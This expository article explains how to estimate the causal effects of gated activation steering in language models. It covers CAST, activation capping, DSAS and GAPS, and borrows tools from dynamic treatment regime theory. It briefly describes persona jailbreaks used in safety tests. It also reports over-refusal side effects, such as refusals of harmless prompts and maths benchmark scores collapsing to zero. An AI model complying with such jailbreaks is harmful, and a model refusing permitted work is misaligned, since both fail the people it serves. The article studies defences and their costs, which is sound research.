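# Estimating the causal effects of state-dependent interventions on model internals

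## What is a state-dependent intervention on a model's internals?

A state-dependent intervention changes a language model's internal computation while the model runs, but only when that computation meets some condition. For example, a program might read one number from the model's internal state as a measure of how harmful a request is, and push the model toward refusing only if the number crosses a threshold. Doctors have long used similar rules, such as seeing a patient every month and prescribing a drug only in the months when blood pressure is too high. Statisticians call these rules dynamic treatment regimes, and have been developing a theory of them since the 1980s because it is hard to tell from patients' records whether a rule has helped. State-dependent interventions on language models raise much the same difficulty, but researchers have hardly applied the theory to them so far.

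### Activations and steering

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. At each token position, a layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the position's vector, so information about the text accumulates from layer to layer. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, or hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so a conversation of 500 tokens produces 16,000 activations.

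After its last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Unless the operator always takes the most likely token, the draw is random, so one prompt can lead to many different replies. Each sampled continuation is called a rollout. Because the model's earlier tokens are part of its input, a small change to an activation early in a reply can change one token and, as a result, everything after it.

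Steering means changing an activation while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed vector at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation that the model computed, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is a number that sets the strength. The vector normally comes from a contrast between two sets of examples. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest method, which takes the average activation over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtracts the average over examples of the unwanted behaviour. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method. It combines 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusing or a complying reply, which gives 10,000 contrasting pairs, and takes the direction along which the resulting activations vary most. The strength has to be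 chosen carefully, because a large $\alpha$ makes the text incoherent and a small one may do nothing. The model's weights don't change, so switching the addition off restores the original model.

The main drawback of plain addition is that it acts on every prompt alike. A vector that makes a model refuse dangerous requests also makes it refuse harmless ones. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the steered model refused to name two countries that use the euro.

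### Two gates

Selective steering requires a score and a gate. The score is a number computed from the activations that measures how strongly a condition such as harmfulness is present. The gate is a rule that uses the score to determine whether or how strongly to steer. A prompt, token or turn is flagged if it meets the gate's condition.

Lee and colleagues call their method conditional activation steering, or CAST. It uses a condition vector $c$, which they extract by contrasting, for example, harmful prompts with harmless ones, and a separate behaviour vector $v$ that induces refusal:

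$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v$$

The term $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The function $f$ is a step: it equals 1 when the similarity is above a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. Writing out the projection gives

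$$\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h) = \frac{|c \cdot h|}{\|c\|\,\|h\|},$$

so the score runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on whether $h$ points along $c$ or against it. (In practice Lee and colleagues pass the projection through a hyperbolic tangent first, and the identity then holds closely only when the entries of the projection are small.)

CAST can steer when the score is above a threshold or when it is below one. Within one model, reversing the comparison flags exactly the complementary set of prompts, which allows rules such as refusing everything except questions about health. A search over the training prompts picks the layer at which to read the score, the threshold, and the side of the threshold that counts as a match. For harmfulness in Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the search chose layer 7 and a rule that steers when the similarity is below 0.048.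 Useful thresholds also differ between models, lying between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr, another open model. A CAST score therefore has meaning only for the model, layer and condition for which it was fitted.

Activation capping, from January 2026, deals with a slower kind of trouble. Over a long conversation a model can drift away from its usual role as a helpful assistant, for instance when the user is in emotional distress, and start to give strange or harmful replies. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, set open models to play characters from a list of 275, recorded the average activation for each, and subtracted the mean over the fully played characters from the average activation of the model in its ordinary role. The difference is a direction $v$, and the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how assistant-like an activation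 is. Capping then applies the rule

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

When the projection is at or above $\tau$, the minimum is zero and the rule changes nothing. If $\tau = 5$ and the projection is 3, the minimum is $-2$ and the rule adds $2v$, which raises the projection to exactly 5 if $v$ has length one. The rule is called a "cap", but it sets a lower limit on the projection.

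Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of 912,000 projections from a mix of ordinary replies and role-play. This is close to the mean for ordinary assistant replies. If ordinary projections are spread about evenly around their mean, roughly half of them fall below $\tau$, so the gate probably acts quite often in conversations where nothing is wrong.

The two gates differ in their mechanics as well as their purpose. CAST reads the activation along one vector and pushes along another, and the push has a fixed size: a prompt that barely crosses the threshold gets the full dose. Capping reads and pushes along the same direction, with a dose equal to the shortfall, so the push shrinks to nothing as the projection approaches $\tau$. Other designs fall in between. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier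 at each layer and use its output, a number $g$ between 0 and 1, to mix the original activation with the steered one:

$$h' = (1-g)\,h + g\,T(h),$$

where $T$ is any steering operation. Fereidouni and colleagues go down to single coordinates of the activation and steer a coordinate only if its current value looks more typical of the unwanted behaviour than of the wanted one.

Some selective methods have no gate. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) edits a small part of the model's weights once, so that the edited model refuses some categories of request. No program monitors the activations at run time, so there is no separate decision whose effect one could study.

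### Once per prompt, or at every token?

A gate's formula doesn't specify how often a program should apply it, and published descriptions of CAST differ on this point. In their main text, Lee and colleagues allow the condition to arise "in the input or generated text". But in their appendix, the program checks the condition only during the first full pass, over the prompt, and if the condition holds, it adds the refusal vector at every later token. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues likewise describe CAST as one yes-or-no decision based on the input, and Kasliwal and colleagues describe it as steering gated by a learned prompt classifier. Fereidouni and colleagues, however, class it as a token-level method and write its gate as a function of the activation at each step of generation.

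The once-per-prompt and token-level versions of CAST are different interventions. The once-per-prompt version applies no steering if the prompt looks harmless, even if the reply becomes harmful halfway through. The token-level version can switch the vector on in the middle of a sentence and off again a few words later. A result reported for "CAST" may come from either version, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which one each paper used.

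A decision point is a moment at which the gate may steer, and the number of decision points varies widely by method. For a 300-token reply, CAST as the appendix describes it has one, and the token-level version has 300. Capping applies at every token and at several adjacent layers. It covers 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, which gives 2,400 and 4,800 decision points for the same reply. Most medical studies of treatment rules deal with a handful of decision points.

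### The vocabulary of treatment regimes

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the standard example in statistics, a physician who treats a patient in several stages and adapts each treatment to the patient's changing state. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) defines a regime as a sequence of rules $d = (d_1, \dots, d_K)$, one for each of $K$ decision points. The rule $d_j$ takes the patient's history, which consists of the measurements so far, $l_1, \dots, l_j$, and the earlier treatments, $a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}$, and returns the next treatment $a_j$.

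For a language model, $l_j$ is the current score and the text added since the previous decision point, and $a_j$ is 1 if the program steers at decision point $j$ and 0 otherwise. The final outcome $Y$ might be a judge's rating of how harmful the finished reply is. The correspondence is close enough to set out in a table.

| In the clinic | In the model |
|---|---|
| Patient | Conversation |
| Clinic visit | Decision point |
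| Symptom | Score |
| Drug | Steering vector |
| Dose | Strength of steering |
| Treatment rule | Gate |
| Later health | Rating of the reply |

Steering can keep affecting a model after the program stops adding the vector. Even if the program adds the vector at only one token, the altered activation remains available to the layers above when the model processes later tokens, and any word that the steering changed remains in the text.

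A regime must specify what to do for every possible history, including unseen ones. "Steer when the score is above 0.5" is incomplete because it doesn't specify when the program reads the score or whether steering stops once the score falls again. The two descriptions of CAST define two regimes that share one formula.

A regime must also use only what is known at the time. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) addresses a related problem, steering LLM agents, which are language models that carry out a task in a series of steps. It distinguishes two kinds of policy. An online policy decides at each step whether to intervene, based on the steps so far. An offline policy uses the whole run to pick a step, then rolls the agent back to it. The online policy fits the statisticians' definition directly, but the offline one fits only if the completed first run counts as part of the history.

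The remaining term is potential outcome, the outcome that would occur under a given regime, whether or not anyone ran it. Write it $Y(d)$. A conversation has one potential outcome with the gate in force, another with no steering, and another with steering at every point, while an ordinary record of the conversation shows only one of them. The effect of a gate $d$, compared with leaving the model alone, is the average difference

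$$E[Y(d)] - E[Y(\text{no steering})],$$

over conversations and over the random draws of tokens. Comparing flagged with unflagged conversations does not give this number, because the flagged ones were riskier to begin with, a bias that epidemiologists call confounding by indication.

### Three assumptions

We need assumptions to connect potential outcomes, some of which are hypothetical, to recorded data. Wang and Tom state the usual assumptions for medical data. The language-model examples here apply their definitions but are not published findings.

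Consistency requires that the recorded outcome equal the potential outcome under the recorded treatments. In symbols, $Y(\bar a) = Y$ whenever the recorded sequence of treatments is $\bar a$, and the same must hold for every intermediate measurement. Consistency fails when one label covers two treatments. Suppose that half of a company's servers steer with $\alpha = 4$ and half with $\alpha = 8$, but the log records both as "steered". Then "the outcome under steering" has no single meaning. The same problem arises when a log records "CAST" without the version. This is easy to fix in software, because the program can record the vector, the layer, the strength and any correction it applies after adding the vector.

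Positivity requires that every available treatment have some chance of occurring at every history that can arise:

$$P(A_j = a_j \mid \bar L_j, \bar A_{j-1}) > 0.$$

Evaluating a single regime requires only the weaker condition that each decision the regime would make had some chance of occurring in the data. The propensity is the probability of steering at a decision point, given the history up to that point. For a gate with a fixed threshold, it is always exactly 0 or 1. Suppose that CAST steers prompts scoring above a threshold of 0.5, and its operator wants to know from the logs what a threshold of 0.4 would have done. The logs contain no steered prompts with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, and collecting more logs under the same threshold would not add any. Capping has the same problem with doses, because the projection completely determines the size of the push. As published, CAST and capping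 both violate positivity by design, which is the most serious obstacle to learning about such gates from their own logs.

Sequential randomisation, also called "no unmeasured confounders", requires that, among cases with the same history, the next treatment be independent of the potential outcomes. In medicine this is usually the doubtful assumption, because a doctor may notice that a patient looks frail, prescribe accordingly and never write it down. A gate, by contrast, is code whose decision depends only on the score and perhaps a random draw, so a log that contains the score contains every reason for the decision. But if a trust-and-safety team switches steering on by hand for accounts that worry it, and the log omits the team's suspicions, the steered conversations will differ from the others in ways that no analyst can adjust for.

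With a deterministic gate, the rule for when to intervene is fully known, but the same state always gets the same treatment, which violates positivity. Medical records often have the opposite problem. Doctors treat similar patients differently, which helps with positivity, but some of their reasons are hidden.

Wang and Tom also list the condition that one individual's treatment not affect another's outcome. This is plausible for separate conversations, but it would fail for agents that share a memory or work on the same files, because steering one changes what the others read.

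### Where the theory came from, and how far it has travelled

The epidemiologist James Robins laid the foundations in a 1986 paper on mortality among workers with long exposure to a hazard. Workers who fall ill tend to leave their jobs, so those with the longest exposure are the ones who were healthy enough to stay, and a dangerous workplace can look safe. Health affects later exposure, which in turn affects later health, and the statistical adjustments of the time could not handle both effects at once. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* (2025) credits the potential outcomes framework to Donald Rubin's 1974 work and Robins's 1986 paper. Robins extended the framework to treatments that change over time. In "Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes" (2003), the statistician Susan Murphy addressed how to find the best rule for choosing treatments. Wang and Tom name her paper and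 a 2004 one by Robins as the pioneering works on that problem. The central idea is to work backwards, first finding the best last decision for every possible history, then the best decision before it, assuming the last one will be made correctly, and so on to the start. This suited chronic illness, which is treated through a long series of adjustments.

A regime is called a policy in reinforcement learning and a controller in control theory. Steering research has so far borrowed from these engineering fields. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gate driven by the model's own state forms a feedback loop, and uses control theory to work out when a simplified version of the loop stays stable. However, a loop can be stable without making the model's replies any safer.

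The link between treatment regimes and activation gates is still mostly a proposal. Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no paper that applies the methods to such a gate, though they could easily have missed work that exists only on blogs or inside companies. Several papers come close. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) combines potential outcomes and positivity with steering, but it uses steering to generate texts, and those texts are the treatment whose effect a later experiment measures. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes an attempt to judge alternative policies from the logs of a deployed health coach, but the policies choose tools and conversational styles and don't change activations, and the pilot had only 23 sessions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026)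 argues more generally that research on model internals needs the concepts of causal inference, but it draws on a different branch of the field, Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions.

The closest work randomises steering in order to steer fewer tokens and preserve fluency. *Right Token, Right Time* computes a probability of steering for each token from the current and recent scores, then decides at random with that probability. An earlier paper by the same group, *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), uses a constant probability. Both procedures generate decisions with known propensities. A constant probability strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies positivity at every token, but the adaptive version can violate it because its formula cuts the probability off at 0 and 1. The group compared whole methods by their average results and did not use the individual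 random decisions to estimate the effect of steering at a given moment.

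## How have these interventions been tested so far?

In most published tests of gated steering, researchers run the model on a fixed set of prompts with and without the intervention, label the replies with a classifier or a second language model, and compare the averages. Both versions answer the same prompts, so the comparison avoids confounding by indication. The results still depend on which prompts the researchers used and how they picked the gate's settings.

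### Refusing harmful prompts

Lee and colleagues fitted CAST's harmfulness condition on 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, covering 45 categories of harm, and an equal number of harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. They tested it on 450 held-out harmful prompts and 500 held-out harmless ones. They ran each of seven models in three versions: unsteered, steered toward refusal on every prompt, and steered toward refusal only when the condition held. The table gives refusal rates for three of the models.

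| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |

For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta had trained to refuse such requests, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. Steering on every prompt raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Testing this version separates the effect of the vector, which produces the refusals, from the effect of the gate, which prevents most refusals of harmless prompts.

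Few harmless prompts are refused. For Hermes 2 Pro, refusals rise from 5 (1.0%) to 12 (2.4%). But most real prompts are harmless, so even a small rate can matter a lot. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful and the Hermes rates carried over, then in 10,000 prompts CAST would add 64 refusals of harmful requests and about 139 refusals of harmless ones. An operator might accept that trade, but it is hard to see from the table alone.

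Refusal is also a narrow outcome because it doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. The gated model's response to the question about countries that use the euro counts as a success because the model answered, even though it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

### Persona jailbreaks

Lu and colleagues tested activation capping on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Their jailbreaks tell the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. They sampled 1,100 pairs of a character and a question, and had a language model judge the replies. The judge agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples. Without capping, the jailbreaks drew harmful replies between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The questions alone did so at most 4.5% of the time.

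They also ran four benchmarks to check whether capping damages the model: 541 problems in following instructions, 1,400 in general knowledge, 1,000 in school mathematics and 171 in emotional intelligence. They tried many combinations of threshold and layers on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The best combinations cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark performance, and some settings slightly raised a few scores.

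The 60% is a relative reduction, so a model that started in the range above would still give harmful replies to roughly 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks. Lu and colleagues also chose the best setting using the same results they report, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new prompts.

The comparison is between the capped model and the unsteered one, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from acting selectively. In a separate experiment on the same kind of jailbreak, Lu and colleagues added the assistant vector at every token, with no gate, and harmful replies also fell. Isolating the gate's contribution would require comparing capping with constant steering at the same layers, with the two adjusted to lower benchmark performance equally.

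### Graded gates and single coordinates

Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), which Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues introduced in December 2025, replaces the on-off gate with a classifier's output $g$. If the steering operation is plain addition, their formula simplifies to

$$h' = h + g\,\alpha v,$$

so a token with $g = 0.1$ gets a tenth of the push. The classifier is a logistic regression, which they trained to tell 32 toxic sentences from 32 harmless ones. They trained it on the average activation of each sentence, because it is often unclear which words make a sentence toxic, but at run time the program applies it to one token at a time.

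Stronger steering generally removes more toxicity but does more damage to the model, so we learn little from comparing two methods at one arbitrary strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore varied the strength and plotted the whole trade-off. They also reported the lowest toxicity each method reached within two limits on damage. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, could fall by at most 3%. The table shows the share of toxic continuations within these limits, averaged over four random seeds.

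| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.4% | 18.5% |
| Constant vector | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| Same vector, scaled by DSAS | 9.8% | 3.5% |
| CAST | 11.1% | 14.1% |

The second and third rows use the same vector and differ only in gating, so comparing them is the fairest test of the gate. DSAS helped on both models, though by only one percentage point on Gemma. CAST did much worse on Gemma than steering with no gate. Its vector differs from the one used for constant steering in the table, so the gate may not be the only cause, but the result shows that selective steering can remove less toxicity than constant steering for the same damage.

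GAPS, the coordinate-level method that Fereidouni and colleagues introduced in September 2026, works on top of such a gate. It first discards coordinates that carry little information about the unwanted behaviour. It scores each coordinate by how often a random unwanted example has a higher value on it than a random wanted one. An uninformative coordinate scores 50%, and with 700 examples of each kind the method keeps only those that score below about 39% or above about 61%. It makes this selection once, in advance. At every token, it then steers a remaining coordinate only if the current value is more likely under a normal curve fitted to the unwanted examples than under one fitted to the wanted examples.

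On Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52% with DSAS, and 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS together. Fereidouni and colleagues compared the methods under the same perplexity budget and a similar MMLU budget. They also tested each part of GAPS separately, which few papers on gates do. Adding only the advance selection to DSAS lowered the rate to 2.06%. Adding only the token-by-token check, which tests whether a coordinate is currently expressing the unwanted behaviour, lowered it to 1.26%, most of the reduction achieved by adding all of GAPS.

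The other results were less striking. On Qwen-3 1.7B, the rate fell from 6.42% unsteered to 4.06% with DSAS and 2.32% with both the token-by-token check and the advance selection, but the check alone did better, at 1.86%. When the aim was to avoid a subject such as football or babies, Gemma-3 with both methods still mentioned it about 53% as often as the unsteered model. The 0.48% is the best result from a sweep over strengths, and that setting only just met the budget, with an MMLU measure of 0.569 against a minimum of about 0.568.

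### Gates on unfamiliar inputs

The tests above use prompts similar to those the researchers used to fit the gate. When other groups tested gates on different inputs, some failed badly.

The starkest case is in mathematics, where three open models scored 0% on two benchmarks with CAST, after scoring between 44% and 96% without it. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported this in *AlphaSteer*, which compared CAST and several other methods with a new one. CAST did fairly well as a defence, raising the average rate of resisting seven kinds of jailbreak from 48.0% to 80.6% on Llama 3.1 8B. The new method has no threshold. It multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, built so that the product is close to zero for ordinary prompts and close to a refusal vector for malicious ones.

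Sheng and colleagues think this happened because the gate flagged the mathematics problems as malicious and so triggered refusals. This is plausible, because Lee and colleagues fitted the original gate to tell harmful requests from everyday instructions, and such data don't determine which side of the threshold an algebra problem will fall on. CAST performed much better on harmless questions that only sound dangerous, where Llama's rate of answering fell from 92.4% to 90.0%. Those questions may be closer to the fitting data than algebra is, even though they look riskier to a person.

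This result should be read with caution, however, because Sheng and colleagues were testing CAST as a rival to their own method, and a more carefully chosen threshold might have prevented the collapse. The number of mathematics problems the gate flagged would be better evidence than the scores, because it would separate mistaken flags from other kinds of damage.

Capping has a similar weakness with languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured Qwen 3 32B's ordinary assistant state in 31 languages. They projected the average activation for each language onto the English assistant direction, at the eight layers that Lu and colleagues had capped, and compared the results with the English thresholds. Only the English average was above the thresholds. In the other 30 languages, the cap would push the average activation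 upward even when the model was behaving normally, most strongly in languages with little text on the web. The cap could change the activations more for a Swahili speaker asking about cooking than for an English speaker whose conversation had begun to drift.

That last example is an extrapolation, because Yoo and colleagues report where the activations lie but not how replies change under the cap. A separate experiment suggests that the direction transfers better than the threshold. They used a persona jailbreak in nine languages and pushed the model toward its assistant state at a constant strength, with no gate. The strongest push reduced the rate of harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. At most strengths, the results did not differ significantly between the English direction and the language's own.

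In both cases the threshold seems to be the fragile part. A test on familiar prompts can confirm that a vector produces refusals, but it gives little evidence of when the gate will apply the vector on unfamiliar prompts.

### Broader evaluation suites

Two suites from October 2026 test for damage more systematically. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) focuses on prompts close to a known failure. It starts from 400 hand-checked cases, 50 for each of eight open models, in which the model gave usable help with a harmful request. The team then generated 29 neighbouring prompts for each case. Nineteen are harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations. Five keep the structure of the original but ask for something harmless, and five are harmless questions that reuse its alarming words.

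A good intervention should make the model refuse the original and its harmful variants and go on answering the harmless neighbours. Canesse and colleagues tested four methods on four models, and tuned them on a separate validation set. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show the pattern. (AdaSteer adjusts the strength of steering using a measure of harmfulness.)

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours not refused | Change in MMLU (points) |
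|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31.2% | 97.1% | |
| Constant vector | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |

Neither MMLU nor the harmless neighbours can replace the other as a test of side effects. CAST did almost no harm to the model's MMLU score but raised its refusal rate on the harmless neighbours from 3% to 29%. MMLU can miss errors that are common near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, because few of its general-knowledge questions come near that boundary. AlphaSteer showed the reverse pattern on Mistral 7B, losing 10.3 points on MMLU but only 3.4 on the harmless neighbours.

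The MMLU figure for CAST is also hard to reconcile with the mathematics results. Llama 3.1 8B is one of the models on which Sheng and colleagues saw accuracy drop to zero, and MMLU includes mathematics questions. Perhaps Canesse and colleagues fitted a better threshold. The test format may also matter, because many multiple-choice tests are graded by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, so a refusal cannot appear.

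Canesse and colleagues selected the original prompts because the model had answered them, yet the unsteered model refused 31.2% of those prompts and their harmful variants. Rewording a successful jailbreak often makes it fail. Without an unsteered comparison on the same variants, a researcher would credit the intervention with refusals that would have happened anyway.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers more methods and more kinds of damage. Its suite, SteerScope, compares 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models using 15 measures. Nineteen of the methods steer activations, two only add text to the prompt, and two change the weights. Each method is used to make replies express a given concept, and the side effects include losses in fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety. No activation method made replies express the concepts more strongly than the better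 prompting method did without also causing more side effects overall.

The method in the suite that most resembles gating learns a steering strength for each token from the current activation. On Gemma 2 2B, the version that acts at all layers raised expression of the concept by 1.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting. But it also made replies less relevant to the user's instruction, by 0.48 points on the same scale, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

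This result is suggestive at most for safety gates. SteerScope doesn't include CAST, DSAS or capping, and its main task requires the concept in every reply, so a gate gains little from staying off. Lee and colleagues, however, compared CAST with prompting on a task where selectivity matters, answering questions on one subject and refusing all others, and CAST did better on most subjects. Prompting takes little effort to test, but the headline results for DSAS, GAPS and capping don't include it as a baseline.

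### What whole-regime comparisons leave out

All of these studies compare complete regimes over a fixed set of prompts. The average difference between regimes is a causal effect. It is the most important number for an operator deciding whether to install a particular gate, if the test prompts resemble the operator's traffic.

It doesn't reveal what steering does at the moments when the gate acts. Consider a gate that makes one decision per prompt. Unflagged prompts get no steering, so the overall effect is

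$$P(\text{flagged}) \times E\big[Y(\text{steering}) - Y(\text{no steering}) \,\big|\, \text{flagged}\big].$$

CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate on harmful prompts by 64 percentage points. The gate could have flagged 80% of those prompts, with steering raising the refusal rate among them by 80 points, or it could have flagged all of them, with steering raising the rate by 64 points. The first case would call for a better gate and the second for a stronger vector, but the overall refusal rates are the same in both. If the gate acts at every token, the effect can't be divided this way, because steering one token changes which later tokens the gate will flag.

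Testing on longer conversations is also limited. Lu and colleagues designed capping for a problem that builds up over many turns, but the headline figures all come from scoring single replies. They also replayed several long conversations with the cap on, but kept the user's messages fixed, so the replays can't show how a user would have responded to the changed replies.

The reported figures also leave out most of the uncertainty from tuning. With 450 test prompts, the 83.3% for Hermes 2 Pro has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. That margin treats the vector, layer, threshold and strength as fixed, but a different sample of training prompts might have led to a different gate. Repeating the whole fitting procedure on new samples would show how much the results vary. Yang and colleagues do something close to this for the expression of concepts, retraining each method on different subsets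 of the same size. Studies of safety gates usually report one fitted gate and its best score.

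## Which effect should be estimated, and why do simple comparisons mislead?

Benchmark studies can run every prompt with and without the gate. An operator whose gate is already in service usually has only its logs, in which the gate steered some prompts and left the rest alone. Simply comparing the harm rates of these two groups can make a working gate look dangerous.

Suppose an operator receives 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are risky and 900 are safe. Without steering, the model would give a harmful reply to 60% of the risky prompts and 1% of the safe ones. The gate flags 80 of the risky prompts and 45 of the safe ones, and steering halves the chance of a harmful reply to any prompt. The table gives the expected number of harmful replies.

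| Prompts | Number | Harmful without the gate | Harmful with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, flagged | 80 | 48.00 | 24.00 |
| Safe, flagged | 45 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Risky, not flagged | 20 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Safe, not flagged | 855 | 8.55 | 8.55 |
| All | 1,000 | 69.00 | 44.78 |

With the gate on, 19.4% of the 125 steered replies are harmful, compared with 2.3% of the 875 unsteered ones. An operator who saw only those two figures might well switch the gate off, which would raise the overall rate of harmful replies from 4.5% to 6.9%.

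The misleading gap of 17 points has two parts. Write $Y(1)$ for the outcome with steering and $Y(0)$ for the outcome without it. Then

$$E[Y(1)\mid \text{flagged}] - E[Y(0)\mid \text{unflagged}] = \underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid \text{flagged}]}_{-19.4} + \underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid \text{flagged}] - E[Y(0)\mid \text{unflagged}]}_{+36.4}.$$

The first part is the effect of steering on the flagged prompts. The second, confounding by indication, is the difference in risk that existed before the program steered anything. This difference is so large here that steering would have to remove about 94% of the harm from flagged prompts before the two groups looked equally safe.

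A more accurate gate makes steering look worse in this comparison. If the gate flagged exactly the 100 risky prompts, 30% of steered replies and 1% of unsteered replies would be harmful, a gap of 29 points. Yet the overall share of harmful replies would fall to 3.9%.

The numbers are invented, but the conditions for the bias exist in real models. Lu and colleagues opened conversations with Qwen 3 32B using 2,750 role-play requests and followed each one with 440 harmful questions. The projection onto the assistant direction after the first turn was moderately correlated with the rate of harmful answers on the second (0.39 to 0.52), and openings at the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Activation capping depends on the same projection, so it intervenes most strongly in the conversations that were most likely to produce harmful answers even without it.

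### The same mistake in medicine

In medicine, an indication is a reason for giving a treatment. Digoxin, an old heart failure drug, shows what happens when that reason also predicts the outcome. The one large randomised trial, published in 1997, assigned 6,800 patients to digoxin or a placebo. *Digoxin Revisited* reports that 34.8% of the digoxin group and 35.1% of the placebo group died over an average of 37 months. The drug therefore made no detectable difference to survival, but it reduced the share of patients admitted to hospital for worsening heart failure from 34.7% to 26.8%.

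Studies without randomisation gave less favourable results for digoxin. *Association is not causation* counts ten estimates from nine of these studies, all in the same broad type of heart failure. Five concluded that digoxin was harmful, four found no effect and one found a benefit. The likely explanation, according to the NHS's *Digoxin–mortality: randomized vs observational comparison in the DIG trial*, is "prescription bias": doctors add another drug when a patient gets worse, so the patients on digoxin are the sicker ones. Patients who had been taking digoxin before the 1997 trial began had a markedly worse outlook than those who had not, and statistical adjustment for the recorded differences between the two groups could not fully explain the gap.

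In the example of the 1,000 prompts, adjusting for whether a prompt is risky would recover the true effect. Among risky prompts, 30% of steered replies are harmful, compared with 60% of unsteered ones. This works only if the operator can tell risky prompts from safe ones and the risky prompts that the gate misses are just like those it catches. Real misses probably differ, since something about them kept the score low. Adjusting for the score itself doesn't help when the threshold is fixed, because prompts with the same score all get the same treatment.

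Comparing the same conversation before and after the gate acts is also unreliable. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the assistant direction, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. The model's position thus depends mostly on the latest message. If a disturbing message pushes the projection down and the next message asks for a recipe, the projection will probably recover with or without a cap. A before-and-after comparison would make that recovery look like an effect of the cap.

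### Five effects of one gate

"The effect of the gate" can mean several quantities, which can differ in size and even in sign. The table gives five of them for the example.

| Comparison | Harm rates | Difference (points) | Safety question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate against never steering | 4.5% and 6.9% | −2.4 | Does installing the gate reduce harm overall? |
| Steering against not steering, flagged prompts only | 19.4% and 38.8% | −19.4 | Does steering work when the gate calls for it? |
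| An opportunity to steer against none | 4.5% and 6.9% | −2.4 | How much does this decision point contribute? |
| Gate against always steering | 4.5% and 3.5% | +1.0 | How much protection does selectivity give up? |
| Gate against random steering at the same rate | 4.5% and 6.5% | −2.0 | Does the condition pick out the right prompts? |

The first row, **never steering**, compares the expected outcomes of two complete regimes. Dawid and Didelez (2010) call a regime's expected outcome its "consequence" in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies*. The published benchmarks estimate this difference for their own prompts, but we can't tell from it whether a disappointing result is due to the gate or the vector.

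The second row isolates the vector's effect by comparing only flagged prompts. Lee and colleagues warn that an imperfect refusal vector may fail to produce refusals even when CAST's condition is correctly met, and this comparison would expose that failure. But it ranks gates poorly because each gate defines its own group of flagged prompts. A gate that flagged only ten risky prompts would have an effect of 30 points among them, better than the 19.4 in the example, while lowering overall harm by 0.3 points.

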